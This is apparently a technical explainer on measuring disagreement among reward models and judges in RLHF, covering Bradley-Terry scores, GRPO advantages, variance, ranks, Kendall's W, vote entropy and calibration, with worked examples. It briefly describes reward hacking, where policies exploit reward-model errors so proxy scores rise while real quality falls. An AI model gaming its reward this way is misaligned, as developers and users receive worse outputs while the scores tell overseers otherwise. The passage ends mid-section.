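# Using disagreement among several reward models to select training samples

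## Why do reward models disagree about the same outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether advice is useful or a summary reads well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a three-part system in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, called the policy, trains on the reward model's scores without moving too far from its starting point. The term "reward model" also covers judges, which are ordinary language models prompted to grade answers.

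Several reward models that score the same outputs form an ensemble, and its members often disagree. Researchers have started to use that disagreement to decide which outputs need a new human label, which are worth training on, and which to leave out. Whether this is sensible depends on why the models disagree.

### From comparisons to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of two answers are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. A training example for a reward model therefore consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number $r(x,y)$.

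The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to the annotators' choices:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores one response 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference, or margin, is 1.5, so the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Here it is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.70 if they chose the second. Lowering the average loss over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores of chosen responses up relative to those of rejected ones.

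The formula uses only the margin between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 82%, so both sets of scores fit the training data equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a constant $C(x)$ that can be added to all the scores for a prompt without changing the fit. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models may therefore score the same answer 3 and 13 and still agree on every comparison for that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model needs testing on held-out pairs and on its downstream effects, because its raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

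### From scores to a trained policy

In the next stage the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each sampled answer is a rollout. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy's answers varied, and it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

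Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the policy's answers with one another. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout receives an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four rollouts have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the tokens of the last rollout more likely and those of the first two less likely. It limits how much the objective can gain from changing any token's probability in one step, and it includes the KL penalty as a separate term. The group mean serves as the baseline here, whereas the older algorithm PPO needs an additional trained network to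 supply one. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

Subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary constant $C(x)$, but dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the reward model. Four rollouts with rewards 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1 receive advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, so a gap of 0.1, which may be only noise, affects the update about as much as a real difference in quality would. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, as *OR Else* (2026) does, but that only guards against groups with almost no spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favors prompts with little variation in reward. It also reports a proposal to drop the division, though this gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few rollouts succeed.

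Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's.

All of these methods optimise a proxy reward for the quality that people want, and a policy trained to maximise it will also exploit the reward model's mistakes. This leads to reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while true quality stagnates or falls. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, summarisers trained for overall quality became too wordy, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The KL penalty slows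 reward hacking but does not correct errors in the reward. An ensemble can correct some of these errors, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes only the errors its members do not share.

### Chance in training

Two reward models can differ even when developers train them the same way on the same data. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and more than one model can fit the preference data.

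Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much random seeds affect reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the seed, and then used further seeds to train five reward models from each copy. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes. The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of sixteen candidate answers, their choices differed more than half the time. This held at every size, on both the summarisation task and a helpfulness task.

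According to the paper, preference data determine how a reward model behaves on text similar to its training text, but not on other text. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward producing this other text. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, with the largest drop under a weak KL penalty. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore tends to grow during the training that relies on its scores.

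Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much scores vary across ten versions of a reward model. They trained the original from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze its body, added nine scoring layers beside the original one, and trained all ten layers on the same data with the same settings. They tested the ten on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected response. For each prompt, they computed the variance, across the ten, of the accepted response's score and of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores. Scores range from 1 to 20.

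| RewardBench subset | Median variance of the accepted response's score | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 in the score column means a standard deviation of 2 points among models trained on the same data with the same recipe. Most of that spread is harmless, because Bradley-Terry training never fixes the zero of the scale. Each scoring layer can settle on its own zero, and the offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. If the two scores varied independently, the variance of the margin would be roughly twice that of a single score, or about 8 to 10. It is far smaller in every subset, and on Reasoning it is close to zero.

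The margin is also the fairer measure because the policy learns from it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a constant per prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. A method that selects samples by the variance of raw scores would flag Safety as the subset with the most disagreement, although disagreement measured by the margin is largest on Chat.

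The remaining disagreement, shown in the margin column, varies widely across pairs. The mean variance of the margin is 0.80 on Chat-Hard, against a median of 0.24, and 0.09 on Reasoning, against a median of 0.01, so a minority of pairs accounts for much of the disagreement. Selecting samples by disagreement is only plausible because of this concentration. The absolute numbers deserve less weight, because the ten reward models are linear layers on one frozen backbone and take the same features as input. Ten fully separate reward models would probably disagree more about the margins.

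### Training data and base models

Reward models from different developers are trained on different preference data and start from different pretrained models, in addition to having different random seeds. Some of each pretrained model's biases remain after reward training.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the effect of the pretrained model a reward model is built from. They trained one reward model from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and another from Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words of individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words of attachment, such as "love", lower. The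 gap shrank over roughly the first third of training on about 77,000 pairs and then stopped shrinking.

In further runs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed substantially once the training set reached about 100,000 pairs, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both at that size. The experiment shows that training reward models on the same data does not ensure that they reward the same replies. Because it tested only one-word replies, it provides little evidence about how often the Llama and Gemma models would rank two full answers differently.

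*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds a related bias on full answers, with reward models ranking outputs from their own base model, or its family, somewhat higher than other reward models do. The bias persists when the source of the preference data is held constant. The preference data also have an effect, since reward models trained on data from Tulu, an open model family, favour Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on a different collection do. An ensemble with different base models may therefore disagree about a rollout partly because one member shares a base model or family with the policy, regardless of the rollout's quality.

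### Comparisons on which people split

Some comparisons have no settled answer for a reward model to learn. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and that OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that several people had labelled independently. After setting aside cases in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was length and level of detail, in 38% of the sampled MultiPref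 pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Prompts that allowed more than one reading accounted for 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other defects, which one annotator may have missed, appeared in 14% and 24%.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more labels could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how many labels are collected, as when people are split between a long answer and a short one. Disagreement that comes from random seeds is epistemic, because more data could settle what the existing data left open. Differences between base models are at least partly epistemic, since more preference pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach, with the variance across members used as the measure of uncertainty.

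That variance does not separate the two kinds cleanly, and it can miss disagreement among people altogether. Standard reward models, which usually learn from the majority vote, tend to score one response clearly higher even when people disagree about which is better. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on a preference and 1.22 points apart where they diverged. Several such models could all score the same response much higher when the choice is a matter of taste.

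Wang and colleagues show that standard deviation alone can be a poor guide to which pairs are ambiguous. They trained ten reward models on one dataset of conversations, changing only the order of the examples, and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the margin between the two responses' scores for every pair. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses merely ask what the user has in mind. The mean margin is 0.0027 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the models must disagree about which response is better, though their preferences are weak. In another pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other offers it. The standard deviation is 0.99, more than four times as large, but the mean is 9.16, so the preference for the refusal is not in doubt. Ranking pairs by standard deviation alone would put the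 address pair ahead of the running pair, so the choice of statistic affects which samples are selected for disagreement.

### Reward models for different qualities

Reward models can also disagree because they measure different qualities, even when chance and ambiguity play no part. A single preference label mixes several qualities. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value detailed explanations, others who want strict refusals of unsafe requests, and others who want the model to redirect the user helpfully. Developers can instead build a separate reward model for each quality, and these models should be expected to conflict. For example, a two-line summary with no false statements should score high for factual accuracy but may deserve a low score for coverage.

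When reward models measure different qualities, their disagreement fits neither kind of uncertainty well. Each model may measure its own quality perfectly, so more labels for either would not reduce the disagreement, and someone has to decide how much each quality counts.

A rollout, pair or prompt is contested when the reward models disagree about it strongly by some stated statistic. The disagreement could have any of these origins, and the best way to handle the sample depends on which one applies. If the disagreement comes from gaps in what the reward models have learned, a label from a trusted source is more useful on that sample than on one they all score alike. If the reward is mostly noise, training on it pushes the policy towards an error, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify the push. If people themselves disagree, another label does little to resolve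 the disagreement. Published methods differ on whether to learn from contested samples or distrust their rewards, so some seek these samples out and others exclude them from training.

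## How is disagreement among reward models measured?

Published methods for selecting samples on which reward models disagree quantify that disagreement in different ways. Some use a statistic for a single rollout, some for a pair of rollouts, and some for a whole prompt. Two reasonable statistics can select different samples from the same scores.

Suppose a policy has written four responses to one prompt, and three reward models have scored each response from 0 to 1.

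| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Models 1 and 2 rank response A first, and model 3 ranks it last. The models differ much less on the other responses. Each variance across models in this example is calculated by dividing by three, the number of models.

### Why raw scores need a common scale

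Bradley-Terry training allows a reward model's scores for a prompt to all be shifted by any constant. The units can also differ, since one judge may grade out of 10 while a trained reward model has no fixed range. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. The paper discusses the variance of one model's rewards across responses, but the same arithmetic applies to variance across models.

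Suppose model 3 graded out of 10, so that its scores became 0, 9, 5 and 3. Its ranking of the responses would stay the same, but the variance of the three scores for B would rise from 0.027 to 15.7, while the variance for A would stay at 0.18. The change of scale would move A from the most contested response to the least contested.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore convert each model's raw score $s_j(x,a)$ for response $a$ to prompt $x$ before comparing it with the others:

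$$r_j(x,a) = \frac{s_j(x,a) - \mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is model $j$'s offset and $\tau_j$ its scale. Both come from a calibration set that shares no data with sample selection, training or evaluation. If a trend in disagreement disappears after scores are adjusted for offset and scale, it is treated as an artifact of units.

Judges need calibration even when they grade on the same scale. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000 with the same rubric. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Correlation does not measure this difference in leniency, because it ignores constant offsets. All twelve judges' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores.

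Calibration removed only part of the error in that study. Correcting each judge's average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160, and also correcting the scale reduced it to 154. Most of the remaining error had other causes. A calibration can also go out of date when a judge model is updated. Scores fell by 133 points from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next.

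A single offset per model also does not correct for offsets that vary by prompt. For example, a judge may give medical answers unusually low scores but rank them just as the other judges do. After global calibration, it will still appear to disagree about every medical answer. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes this effect, and GRPO does the same when it computes advantages.

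### Variance and range of a rollout's scores

Once the scores share a scale, the simplest measure for a single rollout is their variance across the $m$ models. Afrin and Shihab define it as

$$D(x,a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(r_j(x,a) - \bar r(x,a)\big)^2$$

where $\bar r(x,a)$ is the average of the models' scores. In the example, $D$ is 0.18 for A, 0.027 for B, and 0.007 for both C and D. To score a whole prompt, Afrin and Shihab average $D$ over the sampled responses, which gives 0.055 here. The averaging keeps one odd sample from deciding the matter alone, but it also conceals where the disagreement lies. Response A accounts for 82% of the total.

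The range is the highest score minus the lowest. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use it in RaRE, a method that drops disputed rollouts from the training update. They divide the range by the width of the rating scale:

$$d = \frac{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}{L - 1}$$

where ratings run from 1 to $L$. The example's scale already has a width of 1, so $d$ is 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, and 0.2 for C and D.

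With two reward models, range and variance always rank rollouts in the same order, because the variance is a quarter of the squared range. With more models, the two rankings can differ. The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding a model can widen it but never narrow it. A range threshold tuned for two models will therefore tend to flag more rollouts when applied to five.

RaRE's formula also doesn't correct for differences in how harshly judges score. If one of two judges always scores one point lower on a five-point scale, $d$ is 0.25 for every rollout, even though the judges agree about everything else. One of the method's thresholds is 0.30, so a small additional difference would be enough to flag a rollout.

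### Variance of the margin between two responses

For a pair of responses, the natural measure is the variance of the margin:

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[\,r_j(x,a) - r_j(x,b)\,\big]$$

Subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels any offset that a model applies to the whole prompt, but differences in the models' units remain. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a method that sends contested prompts for new labels, uses the variance of this reward difference across models to choose which response to compare with one already picked.

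| Pair | Margins under models 1, 2, 3 | Mean margin | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.2, 0.4, −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.327 |
| A − C | 0.5, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.187 |
| A − D | 0.8, 0.7, −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.247 |
| B − C | 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.047 |
| B − D | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| C − D | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.007 |

The three pairs that include A have by far the largest variances. As with the running and address pairs of Wang and colleagues, the variance alone does not show which pairs have an uncertain winner. A against D has a larger variance than A against C, although the average preference for A is four times as large against D as against C.

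### Ranks and what they lose

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to replace each model's scores with ranks, where 1 is the best. The ranks of A to D are 1, 2, 3, 4 under model 1; 1, 3, 2, 4 under model 2; and 4, 1, 2, 3 under model 3. Ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of a model's scores, including a change of units or offset.

The variance of a response's rank across the models is 2 for A, 0.67 for B, and 0.22 for both C and D. In this example, rank variance puts the responses in the same order as score variance, but the two orders can differ because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. Model 2 ranks C above B because of a difference of 0.1, and a difference of 0.001 would have produced the same ranking. When a policy produces several responses of nearly equal quality, small score differences can change their ranks from model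 to model and make the models appear to disagree strongly.

A response's rank also depends on the other responses in the group. If the policy had produced three more responses a little worse than A, model 3 could still have ranked A last, but in seventh place instead of fourth. The rank variance of A would then rise from 2 to 8, even though no model's score for A changed.

Averaging ranks assumes that the step from first to second place counts as much as the step from third to fourth. Afrin and Shihab argue that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across models. They recommend using held-out data to learn a mapping from each model's scores to a common target when the raw scores have no meaningful intervals. One option is isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never decreases as the raw score rises.

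### Agreement between whole rankings

Kendall's tau compares two models' rankings of the same responses. It counts the pairs of responses that both models put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four responses make six pairs. Models 1 and 2 differ only on the order of B and C, so their tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Models 1 and 3 agree on three pairs and differ on three, for a tau of 0. Models 2 and 3 agree on two and differ on four, for a tau of −0.33. The mean tau over the three pairs of models is 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no overall tendency to agree.

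Tau gives every reversed pair the same weight. Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so it gives more weight to large ones, as *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) explains. For models 1 and 3, tau is 0 but Spearman's correlation is −0.2, because A drops from first place to last.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, written $W$, summarises any number of rankings at once. Let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that the $m$ models give to response $i$, and let $\bar R = m(n+1)/2$ be the average of these sums over the $n$ responses. Let $S$ be the total of the squared distances of the rank sums from that average. If there are no ties, $W$ is $S$ divided by the largest value it can take, which identical rankings produce:

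$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

The more the models agree, the further apart the rank sums are, because one response gets all the first places and another gets all the last places. In the example the sums are 6, 6, 7 and 11, and their average is 7.5. The squared distances from that average add up to 17, and the maximum possible is $9 \times 4 \times 15 / 12 = 45$, so $W = 17/45 = 0.38$.

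That number is easy to misread. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes 0 as the value for rankings that are essentially random, but random rankings average $1/m$. The reason is visible in a conversion that *GYROval* (2026) uses to turn $W$ into the mean Spearman correlation between pairs of raters:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

Unrelated rankings have a mean correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0, which corresponds to a $W$ of $1/m$. With three models this baseline is 0.33, so the example's $W$ of 0.38, equivalent to a mean correlation of 0.07, is barely above chance. Three random rankings of four responses would produce a $W$ at least as high a little under half the time. To account for chance agreement, *GYROval* simulates 20,000 sets of random rankings for each combination of raters and items, and reports the mean and 95th percentile next to the measured value. It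 also corrects $W$ for ties, which are common when judges grade in whole numbers.

$W$ is computed for a whole prompt, so it doesn't show which response causes the disagreement. Without A, the same three models have a $W$ of 0.78 on B, C and D. A method that discarded the whole prompt for its low $W$ would lose those three responses even though the models disagree mostly about A.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) observes that $W$ equals 1 for any quantity that every rater assigns identically, even if it is unrelated to what the researcher wants to study. For example, three reward models that ranked answers purely by length would have perfect concordance.

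### Vote entropy over each model's top choice

Vote entropy also describes a whole prompt, but it looks only at the winners. Each model votes for the response it scores highest. If a fraction $\hat p_i$ of the models vote for response $i$, the vote entropy is

$$VE = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i \log \hat p_i$$

with responses that get no votes contributing 0. In the example A gets two votes and B gets one, so the entropy is $-(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.64$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The minimum is 0, when all models choose the same response. The maximum here is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, when each of the three chooses a different one.

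AERO uses vote entropy to decide which prompts need a label from the oracle. To explore, it picks a reward model from the ensemble at random and takes the response that model scores highest. Vote entropy suits this method because it measures how much the chosen response depends on which model is picked.

The entropy depends only on which response each model ranks first. If every model ranks A first, the entropy is 0, even if they rank B, C and D in completely different orders. The entropy also doesn't measure how much the top-ranked responses differ. Singhal and colleagues sample 20 responses per prompt from the same policy, and some may be close paraphrases. A split vote between two paraphrases raises the entropy as much as a split between a correct answer and a wrong one.

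### Win-rate gap

All the statistics so far treat the reward models equally, but in some training set-ups only one model supplies the reward and the others check it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which applies extra regularisation to selected samples when training image generators, measures how much better a sample does under the optimised reward than under the others.

They first compute a sample's win rate under each reward model, meaning the number of other samples in the batch that score lower, divided by the batch size $B$:

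$$w(y_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{1}(y_i > y_j)$$

where $y_i$ is the sample's score under that model. The gap is the win rate under the optimised reward $\tilde R$ minus the mean win rate under $K$ auxiliary reward models $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$:

$$U(x_i) = w\big(\tilde R(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_k(x_i)\big)$$

Here, model 1 is the optimised reward and the four responses are the batch. Response A beats the other three under model 1, for a win rate of 0.75. Its win rates under models 2 and 3 are 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375, so the gap is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. The gaps for B, C and D are 0, −0.25 and −0.125.

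Unlike a variance, the gap has a sign. A large positive gap means the optimised reward rates a sample far higher than the other models do, which is expected when a policy has found a flaw in its own reward. A negative gap means the optimised reward rates the sample lower than the others do. The gap therefore depends on which model the policy is training on. If model 3 were the optimised reward, B would have the largest gap, at 0.375, and A the smallest, at −0.75.

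Averaging across the auxiliary models hides disagreement among them. B's gap of 0 suggests agreement, even though its win rate is 0.25 under model 2 and 0.75 under model 3. Win rates also reflect only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are.

### Conflicts between advantages

The policy learns from advantages rather than scores, so a method can also measure disagreement there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, train a policy on several rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. They compute a separate GRPO advantage for each reward. The example's advantages are:

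| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.24 | 0.58 | −0.41 | −1.40 |
| Model 2 | 1.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| Model 3 | −1.30 | 1.45 | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The stricter of the method's two rules flags a rollout if any two of its advantages have opposite signs. An advantage of exactly 0 does not conflict with any other. The rule flags A, B and C but not D, which all three models score below the group average.

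Sign conflict ignores magnitude. It flags B because model 2 gives it an advantage of −0.20, although model 3 gives it the largest advantage in the table. It also flags more rollouts as the ensemble grows. If signs were independent coin flips, three models would agree on the sign for a quarter of rollouts, and five would agree for one in sixteen.

The milder rule compares the net advantage with the total. With weights $w_j$ for the rewards, and $A_j$ for the rollout's advantage under reward $j$, the ratio is

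$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\big|\sum_j w_j A_j\big|}{\sum_j |w_j A_j| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages point the same way, and near 0 when they cancel. The method discards rollouts whose ratio does not exceed a threshold. The paper calls the ratio SNR, for signal-to-noise ratio, by analogy with signal processing, but the formula contains no estimate of noise. Two perfectly accurate reward models for different qualities would produce a low ratio whenever a rollout is good in one respect and bad in the other.

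With equal weights, the ratios are 0.34 for A, 0.82 for B, 0.02 for C and 1 for D. The models now appear to agree almost fully on B, because model 2's slight disagreement barely reduces the total.

C has the lowest ratio, although its scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 are close together, because it is close to average. The three models' group means are 0.525, 0.55 and 0.425, so C falls slightly below the first and slightly above the other two. Its advantages of −0.41, 0.20 and 0.23 are small and nearly cancel, with a sum of 0.02, while their absolute values sum to 0.84. The ratio depends on the proportion that cancels, however small the advantages are. Discarding C removes almost nothing from the update, whereas discarding A would remove a net advantage of 1.34.

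### Which samples does each statistic flag?

The table below collects the statistics that apply to a single rollout.

| Statistic | A | B | C | D | Most contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.007 | A |
| Score range | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| Rank variance | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 | A |
| Win-rate gap, model 1 optimised | 0.375 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 | A |
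| Win-rate gap, model 3 optimised | −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | B |
| Sign conflict | yes | yes | yes | no | A, B and C |
| Net-to-total ratio (low means contested) | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1 | C |

For the whole prompt, $W$ is 0.38, the mean tau is 0.11, and the vote entropy is 0.64 nats. Margin variance is largest for the pair A and B.

A developer who drops the single most contested rollout would drop A, B or C, depending on the statistic used to measure disagreement. Dropping A removes the response that two of the three models score highest, while dropping C has almost no effect on training. Two papers may therefore reach different conclusions about contested samples because their statistics select different samples.

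### Noise within one judge

A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. A language model judge that writes out its grade may not, because it samples its output at random. Some of the apparent disagreement between two such judges can therefore be noise that would also appear if one judge graded the same text twice.

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured this noise with Kendall's $W$. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions. A larger Qwen3 model graded every response 16 times from 1 to 10. They treated the 16 gradings as 16 judges and computed $W$ for each prompt. The median was 0.614, with a long tail of lower values. For some responses, the standard deviation of the grades reached about 4.5, which is close to the maximum for this scale and means the grades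 were split between the two ends.

Patel and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a $W$ of at least 0.9 for stable training, but they call this a conjecture and do not test it. The judge's average grades varied mainly between prompts and much less between responses to the same prompt. If a prompt's eight responses are about equally good, even slight noise will reorder them and lower $W$, so a median $W$ of 0.614 does not mean that the typical grade is very noisy.

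The number of gradings matters when comparing $W$ across studies. By the conversion above, a $W$ of 0.614 over 16 gradings corresponds to a mean Spearman correlation of 0.59. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark of agricultural advice, reports values of $W$ between 0.69 and 0.87 for three judges. Its lowest value is higher than 0.614 but corresponds to a lower correlation, 0.54.

*MIRAGE* also runs each judge three times on the same samples and reports a separate statistic for the repeats. This separates disagreement between judges from variation across each judge's own runs, whereas a single variance over all the grades would mix the two.

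The share of score variation that is noise depends on what the judge is grading. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges grade responses to 29 questions 50 times each, and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated gradings of the same response. The standard deviation of these repeats was about 0.60 points, while the average gap between competing responses was 0.19 to 0.36 points. In Sunkavalli's essay study, where each judge graded every essay three times, differences between repeated gradings accounted for 7.8% of the variance. One likely reason is that the essays varied widely in quality, which makes the same amount of noise a smaller share of the total.

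Sunkavalli's figures also allow an estimate of what the variance across judges would contain if each judge graded an essay only once:

| Source of variation between judges on one essay | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's overall severity | 4,048 | 42% |
| A judge's severity on a particular essay question | 245 | 3% |
| A judge's view of the particular essay | 3,471 | 36% |
| Noise between repeated gradings | 1,877 | 19% |

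Only about a third of the raw variance reflects disagreement about the particular essay, which is the part useful for selecting samples. Calibration can remove the variance in the first row. Averaging three gradings per judge would reduce the variance in the last row to about 626, but would require three times as many gradings.

RaRE estimates a judge's own uncertainty with less compute. From a single call, it computes the variance of the probability distribution that the judge assigns over possible ratings. This variance differs from disagreement between judges. Two judges that are each split evenly between a 2 and a 4 are both uncertain, but $d$ is 0 because they have the same expected rating of 3. If one judge is certain of a 2 and the other is certain of a 4, $d$ is 0.5 on a five-point scale even though neither is uncertain.

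*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) asks a judge for an interval $[a,b]$ instead of a single score and takes $(b-a)^2/12$ as the variance, which assumes every score in the interval is equally likely. The prompt tells the judge to widen the interval when people are likely to disagree. The variance therefore reflects the judge's estimate of how divided people are, which is not what running the judge again would measure.

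A trained reward model can also be uncertain in this sense, even though its score for a given response never varies. AERO converts each model's margin for a pair into a preference probability and averages the entropy of these probabilities over the ensemble. It excludes pairs whose average is above 0.6, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. A single model's entropy exceeds 0.6 when its probability is between 0.29 and 0.71. The filter is sensitive to the scale of the scores. On the example's scale from 0 to 1, A against B has an average entropy of 0.65, so the filter would exclude the pair. If all the scores were ten times as large, the average would be 0.15 and the pair would pass, even though the three models would still be split two to one.

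## Does disagreement show that a reward is wrong?

Response A in the earlier example received scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. If the three reward models aim at the same quality, at least one of them is wrong. But a policy that trains on the ensemble usually receives the average, here 0.6, and the average may be right. For any response,

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - q)^2 = (\bar r - q)^2 + D$$

where $J$ is the number of models, $q$ is the true quality, $\bar r$ is the average score and $D$ is the variance across models, which is 0.18 for response A.

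| True quality | Average squared error of the three models | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

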